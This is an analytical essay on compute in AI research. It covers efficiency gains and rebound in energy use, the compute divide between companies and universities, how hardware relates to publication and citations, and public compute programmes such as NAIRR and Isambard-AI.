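In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2.79 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, and adds that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated. Chip companies' share prices fell sharply after R1's release, presumably because investors thought developers would need fewer chips.

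Developers bought more computing power. Fernandez and colleagues recount that Microsoft's chief executive invoked Jevons' paradox to reassure people that efficiency would make demand for AI "skyrocket". Epoch AI estimated that by April 2026 the American data-centre boom was larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

Some of the extra spending was planned too early for DeepSeek's efficiency to have caused it. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island. President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, the day after R1 came out, which was too soon for R1 to have prompted it. The case shows that spending didn't fall after a striking gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show that the gain increased spending.

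A likely reason, according to Epoch AI's article, is that companies with a lot of compute can copy efficient methods as easily as companies with little, especially when the inventor publishes them. If two competitors both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold, and neither can safely buy fewer chips.

DeepSeek's low training figures also leave out money and electricity used elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues say that its efficiency was possible only because it used synthetic data from earlier language models, which other companies had spent heavily to train. R1 also uses more electricity per answer because it is a reasoning model. If each answer takes 2.5 watt-hours, ten times the figure used earlier for an ordinary query, 430 million answers would use as much electricity as Raza and colleagues estimate for training V3. ChatGPT's users send that many messages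 in about four hours.

### Savings that spread to larger models

Supporters of modest-compute research can answer that its own electricity use matters little, because a method that a small group discovers can save energy in every larger model that uses it. One of the thousand groups uses about 90 MWh a year. If it found a way to cut the electricity used by a training run the size of Grok 4's by 1 percent, applying the method once would save 3.1 GWh, about as much as 35 such groups use in a year.

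Some research into more efficient models has saved more energy than it used, though on a small scale. The architecture search behind the "five cars" estimate did so through a single later model. Another search used 6.2 MWh and found Primer, a design that matches the original Transformer's quality and trains 4.2 times as fast. Patterson and colleagues calculate that such a search saves energy overall if people train the resulting design more than a few times. Barnett's list suggests that small groups could find many more methods useful to frontier developers.

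I think this is the best argument that modest-compute research is good for the climate, but it holds only if the developer doesn't go on to train more or larger models than it had planned.

A company that wants the best model its chips can produce in three months will use the 1 percent of compute it saves for more training, so its electricity use will stay the same. Frontier developers have mostly behaved this way.

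The case that modest-compute research lowers total emissions is stronger where people need a task done to a fixed standard. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in training emissions within each task. For machine translation, emissions peaked in 2019 and then fell. The sample is small and may not represent the field, but it suggests that efficiency gains can keep training emissions from rising once a system is good enough for its users.

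Norms as well as methods can spread, and judging by Chiu's samples, papers already report their compute more often than they did in 2019. If reviewers came to expect small experiments, students might keep the habit when they move to industry. But conferences have no control over companies' products, even though they can reject wasteful papers. Raza and colleagues concede that voluntary carbon disclosure has had little effect on emissions in other industries, and that transparency alone won't be enough.

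Raising the price of compute or limiting the total available would make the saving more secure. Luccioni and colleagues cite evidence that policies which raise the cost of a resource can limit rebound. Suppose a new method halves the GPU-hours per study and the university doubles its charge per GPU-hour. Each study then costs the same as before, so researchers have no financial reason to run more of them. The university could return the money to the groups as a fixed grant, though some would probably spend it on compute. A simpler rule would be to replace an old cluster with a smaller one.

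### Evidence that would show a net saving

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* describes research on AI's systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual. A fairly ordinary experiment could provide data on the effects of modest-compute research. A university could give efficient training software and advice to a randomly chosen half of its research groups, and offer the same help to the rest two years later. It would record every group's total GPU-hours and electricity, including failed runs and any compute rented elsewhere.

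Suppose the groups without the software averaged 75,000 GPU-hours a year and the software halved the compute per study. With no rebound, the groups with the software would average 37,500. If they averaged 60,000 instead, extra activity would have cancelled 60 percent of the expected saving, leaving a net saving of 15,000 GPU-hours per group. The groups would need separate allocations, because on a shared cluster other groups would use the compute that one group saved to run extra experiments, which would distort the comparison.

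Lower use by the groups would not prove that emissions had fallen unless the university also showed that it had bought fewer GPUs or left machines switched off, and had not given the spare capacity to someone else. For methods that spread to industry, researchers would need annual electricity totals for research, training and use from developers before and after they adopted the method, and from similar developers that did not adopt it. Fernandez and colleagues' life-cycle approach would help because it compares the total energy needed to provide the same service, so researchers could see whether a saving in training had increased the energy used for each answer. Few companies publish any of these figures.

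## Whether modest compute widens access to research

Epoch AI's database lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them and universities made one, according to Stanford HAI. But academics still write most AI papers. Of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, 68 percent came from academia and about 11 percent from industry. Whether cheaper experiments widen access therefore depends on what people want to do. A student with one GPU can already write a publishable paper, but can't build a leading model or find out how a company trained one.

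### How the compute divide opened

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) coined the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing power between large technology companies and less prestigious universities. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest, and the method suddenly became popular. Few researchers had expected this, so they could treat it as a natural experiment. They used conferences in other parts of computer science, which the change barely affected, to estimate how many papers each group would otherwise have published at AI conferences.

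Compared with that estimate, large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Companies also chose their academic partners mainly from elite universities.

This is good evidence that the field became more concentrated after 2012, but weaker evidence that compute was the cause, because the new methods also raised the value of scarce experts and private datasets. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing the vocabulary of the papers, and found that large companies published more on deep learning than universities did. But better staff or more data might also explain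 this gap, and they attribute it to compute only "in part".

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Universities made about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. About 30 percent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, but some had much the same as a university group.

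Money only partly explains why academics use less compute than companies. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that many academics prefer questions that need little compute. Academics who choose such questions haven't been shut out of larger projects. The bigger loss may be independent scrutiny, since academics without large clusters can do little to check how companies' models work. Companies could help by publishing more, but developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

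### What researchers have now

Most academic work on large models uses only a few GPUs. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 used a median of four. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 2025 language-processing papers that gave a GPU count, 36 percent used one or two and only 12 percent used nine or more.

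The chips themselves have become much better. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median paper's hardware had a peak speed of about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is what four A100s provide. That is almost a 14-fold increase in five years, so a group with typical equipment in 2020 would have fallen well below the median by 2025 if it hadn't upgraded.

Researchers can make up for a small cluster by waiting longer. Khandelwal and colleagues showed in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) that four GPUs could train a copy of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, whereas its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. A doctoral student could wait 18 days once or twice, but training 20 versions of the model to compare them would take about a year on the same four GPUs.

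The gap is far wider between countries. Authors in Sub-Saharan Africa contributed to 0.83 percent of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, and those in Latin America and the Caribbean to 1.21 percent. The count covers only work in English. Excluding the 37 percent of publications with no known affiliation raises Sub-Saharan Africa's share to 1.3 percent, but the region has about 15 percent of the world's people.

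Lack of compute is a serious barrier to research, alongside low salaries, limited doctoral training and unreliable electricity. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only about 5 percent of African AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. At $2 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs about $17,500. An American research grant can cover that, but it is roughly eight times Kenya's annual income per person. Modest-compute methods help most here, because a small LoRA adaptation that takes one GPU-hour costs $2.

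### What researchers say they lack

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones.

The respondents were more concerned about people and data than about compute. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for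 lack of compute.

Academics paid less than industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project, but did not report using significantly fewer GPU-hours. Many academics used university machines, which may seem free to the person using them. Academics were more likely to say their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were no more worried than industry researchers that a shortage would limit their future work.

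These answers suggest that cheap compute alone would not widen access to research. A group that can't find a good engineer or a usable dataset gains little from a free GPU. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute without addressing those shortages could worsen inequality, presumably because groups that already have staff and data could make better use of the subsidy.

But compute also mattered to many respondents. In the previous two years, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little. The 43 percent who had never rejected a project for that reason may have learned to consider only projects that fit the compute they had. Someone who has only ever had four GPUs doesn't plan a study that needs 1,000, so they never have to reject one. This would also explain why the heaviest users of compute worried most about running short.

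A university's shortage of experts may also result partly from a shortage of GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues list computing resources among the things companies can use to attract academics.

The survey also had a low response rate. The researchers' contact lists held about 31,000 names, and they received 533 responses, fewer than one for every 50 names. Nearly all the responses came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which large language models became the focus of much of the field. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, rose from 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. A survey today might well find more concern about compute.

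### Compute and getting published

Hao and colleagues studied 6,517 papers on foundation models and surveyed 229 first authors, covering 312 papers. Academics led 4,851 of the papers studied and industry researchers led 1,425. In both sectors, institutions with any papers averaged about eight each. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pretraining, the stage that needed the most GPUs. Researchers mostly ran or adapted existing models, especially Meta's openly available Llama.

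Hao and colleagues say in their introduction that greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but their data can't establish this because only ICLR publishes the papers it rejects. At ICLR, the 613 rejected or withdrawn papers had fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions looked very similar. Averages are also a poor guide here. The mean for accepted papers was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median, so a few enormous projects must account for most of it.

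The median of four GPUs may be too low. Only 17 percent of the papers gave a number of GPUs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published figure with what the author told them, and 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some hadn't counted experiments that were dropped from the final version. A newcomer who budgets for the hardware described in a published paper could therefore run out of compute before finishing a similar study.

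### Compute and citations

Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed and called the result its GPU capability. They then compared this with how often other researchers cited the paper.

Hardware capability was far more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most powerful hardware had between 83.9 and 89.9 percent of all the capability but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations. They would have received about 20 percent if hardware had nothing to do with citations, so the better-equipped papers did have an advantage.

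The table shows the change associated with ten times the capability, for instance 40 A100s instead of four. The estimates adjust for year, conference, topic and team size.

| Outcome | Change with ten times the capability |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank in a broader comparison | 1.3 points higher, but possibly zero |
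| Chance of being in the most-cited 10 percent | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Expected number of citations | 61 percent higher |
| Chance of an award | 0.9 percentage points higher, but possibly zero |

By the first measure, an average paper would rise from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th, which seems a small gain for 36 extra GPUs. The 61 percent figure for average citations is much larger because the average depends heavily on a few papers that thousands of people cite, whereas a percentile rank gives those papers no extra weight. More hardware may do little for a typical paper but improve the odds of a famous one. A rise of 3.8 points in the chance of reaching the top tenth is also large, since that chance is normally about 10 percent.

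Chen and colleagues stress that hardware capability adds only 0.4 percent to the share of variation in citation rank that their model explains. Hardware is therefore a poor predictor of a paper's success, which is encouraging for researchers who don't have much of it. Better hardware could still be a useful advantage, because so many other things affect citations that its effect could explain very little of the variation.

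The results also do not show that GPUs cause citations, since well-known groups tend to have more of both. Controlling for the earlier records of authors and institutions reduced the estimated effect on citation rank only slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.7 among papers with full data. Other differences between the groups could still explain the remaining 2.7 points.

The hardware measure is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues could identify no GPU in about half of the papers, and only 38.5 percent gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. The measure leaves out how long the chips ran, so eight chips count the same whether they ran for an hour or a year. Researchers who sent prompts to a commercial model such as GPT-4 may have reported no hardware, although their work relied on an enormous training run. Their access depends on the price of queries and the company's willingness to provide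 the model.

### The researchers these studies miss

Both studies look mainly at papers that conferences accepted, so they miss people who never submitted one. Suppose 100 groups want to study language models, but 40 publish nothing because they can't afford four GPUs. The other 60 can afford at least four, and they all publish and receive similar numbers of citations. Anyone who analysed only the published papers would conclude that compute hardly matters, although the lack of it had kept out 40 percent of the groups.

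The Georgetown survey has a milder form of the same problem, because Gelles and colleagues found respondents through their papers in leading journals and conferences or their jobs in industry. Ahmed and Wahed's method partly avoids the problem, because a university that leaves the field still appears in their results as a fall in its number of papers. They found that lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than expected.

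The evidence suggests that researchers who already have a few GPUs, some expertise and a place to work can publish papers that others cite, and that more hardware gives them a moderate advantage at most. None of these studies shows whether modest-compute methods bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of research.

### Changing what reviewers demand

Small experiments can help newcomers only if conferences accept them. Diaz-Rodriguez wants each paper to start from an idea about how models work, use it to predict a visible pattern, and test for that pattern with the simplest model that suits the claim. Reviewers would stop asking for bigger models or datasets unless the paper makes claims about them, and wouldn't reject a paper mainly because it sets no new record on a standard test.

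In a hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that language models stay closer to a topic when the prompt is longer. The researcher makes prompts of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 documents and measures how similar each answer is to its prompt. The researcher tests three open-weight models and, as a control, an older kind of network that should not show the effect. A reviewer might ask for much longer prompts and the latest commercial models, but Diaz-Rodriguez argues that this would make the study more expensive without improving the test. If someone else had paid to train the models, a small laboratory could do the whole experiment, because the largest of the three has 20 billion parameters and would fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

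Critics reply that researchers can tune a small, specially designed test, perhaps without noticing, until it confirms what they already believe. Standard tests are harder to manipulate and easier to compare. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that clear predictions and controls make a targeted test just as rigorous. That is reasonable if the researcher writes down the prediction before running the experiment. Reviewers also have good reason to ask about size when a paper recommends a method for large models, since some gains shrink as models grow. The author can then test the method on a larger model or limit the claim to the sizes already tested.

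It's uncertain how much new rules would achieve. ACL and EMNLP, two of the conferences in Chen and colleagues' study, already tell reviewers not to penalise simple methods, as Hao and colleagues note, yet the typical paper's hardware has kept getting more powerful. Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR also used similar hardware, which suggests that reviewers don't simply reward papers for using more powerful GPUs. But researchers may abandon a small study before submitting it because they expect reviewers to dismiss it, and acceptance figures would not show that. Changing the rules costs almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify it.

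### Giving researchers public compute

Governments can also give researchers the GPUs they lack. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers and students computing time, data, models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk reports that NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026.

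That month NSF announced an operations centre to turn the successful parts of the pilot into "a sustained national capability". The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run it with a partner in Texas and receive $35 million over five years. The money covers management and coordination but not research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends on chips from other programmes and more than 25 private partners. Gelles and colleagues mention earlier proposals to spend $2.25 billion on NAIRR, 64 times as much as the new award.

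In August 2026 the US NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will provide compute and data to researchers, students and teachers. If the hubs spent the whole $100 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, they would get 50 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's final training run. NSF has also awarded $83 million for shared data systems, which may ease the shortage of data that the Georgetown respondents described.

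Europe has more experience of training language models on public machines. BLOOM and Lucie were trained on France's Jean Zay supercomputer. By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, in July 2025. India subsidises GPU rental for researchers and start-ups, and its government said in 2025 that it had made 38,000 GPUs available at less than a dollar an hour.

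Public clusters would not let universities keep up with the largest companies. Jean Zay's H100 section supplied 11.4 million GPU-hours in a year, so it would need more than 21 years to match Grok 4's final training run. Isambard-AI would need about five years. But researchers can still use a public cluster to repeat the pretraining of a medium-sized model with different data, which few university groups can afford.

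How a scheme chooses its projects matters as much as its size. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies tend to overlook, such as studying how large models behave, making them safer, and building models for neglected diseases or languages with little written text. A committee that simply picks the most impressive applications would probably favour the elite universities that already have the most GPUs. Newcomers also need engineers to help them use a large machine, so it makes sense to spend NAIRR's money on training and support.

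National schemes do little for researchers in countries that can't afford one. An international scheme could help these researchers without new machines by reserving time for them on existing supercomputers. One percent of Isambard-AI's capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for about 950 full fine-tunes at Raza and colleagues' upper estimate of 500 GPU-hours each.

Researchers could also use public compute schemes to measure how much access to compute matters. These schemes usually get more applicants than they can support, so a study could check whether applicants who just qualified were more likely to still be publishing in the field three years later than those who just missed out. Unlike a study of published papers, this would include people who gave up.

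### The energy cost of wider access

Public compute widens access by letting researchers run more experiments, so it normally uses more electricity. At 1.28 kWh per GPU-hour, the 50 million hours in the example above would use 64 GWh. That would emit about 31,000 tonnes of CO2e with gas power, but only about 1,400 tonnes with the French electricity that supplied Lucie. A government can therefore widen access and avoid most of the emissions by choosing a site with low-carbon electricity.

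Supporters of a public scheme should admit that it will raise energy use rather than present it as green. The increase would be small compared with the industry's growth. It's hard to justify asking a student in Nairobi to save the electricity when companies use far more on a single model.

### Whether praising thrift entrenches the divide

Praise for small experiments could give universities and governments an excuse not to pay for larger ones. If a ministry believes that good academic work needs only four GPUs, it can refuse to buy more and present the refusal as a matter of principle. Companies would keep training large models, while universities would study small models or whichever large ones companies chose to release. Companies would then be left to assess their own most powerful systems.

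Company releases already shape what academics study. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying Google's BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Much of that research was valuable, and people with little money could do it. But Google decided which model they could study, and a company can stop releasing models at any time.

There is no evidence yet that enthusiasm for frugal research has led to budget cuts. The risk of cuts also depends on how people express the idea. A rule that academics should use little compute would entrench the divide. An alternative is to expect every experiment, whether run by Google or a student, to be as large as its claim requires and no larger. This rule would also help students justify requests for more compute. A public computing scheme could require applicants to test their idea on a few GPUs first,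 then give large allocations to those who show why a small experiment can't answer the question.
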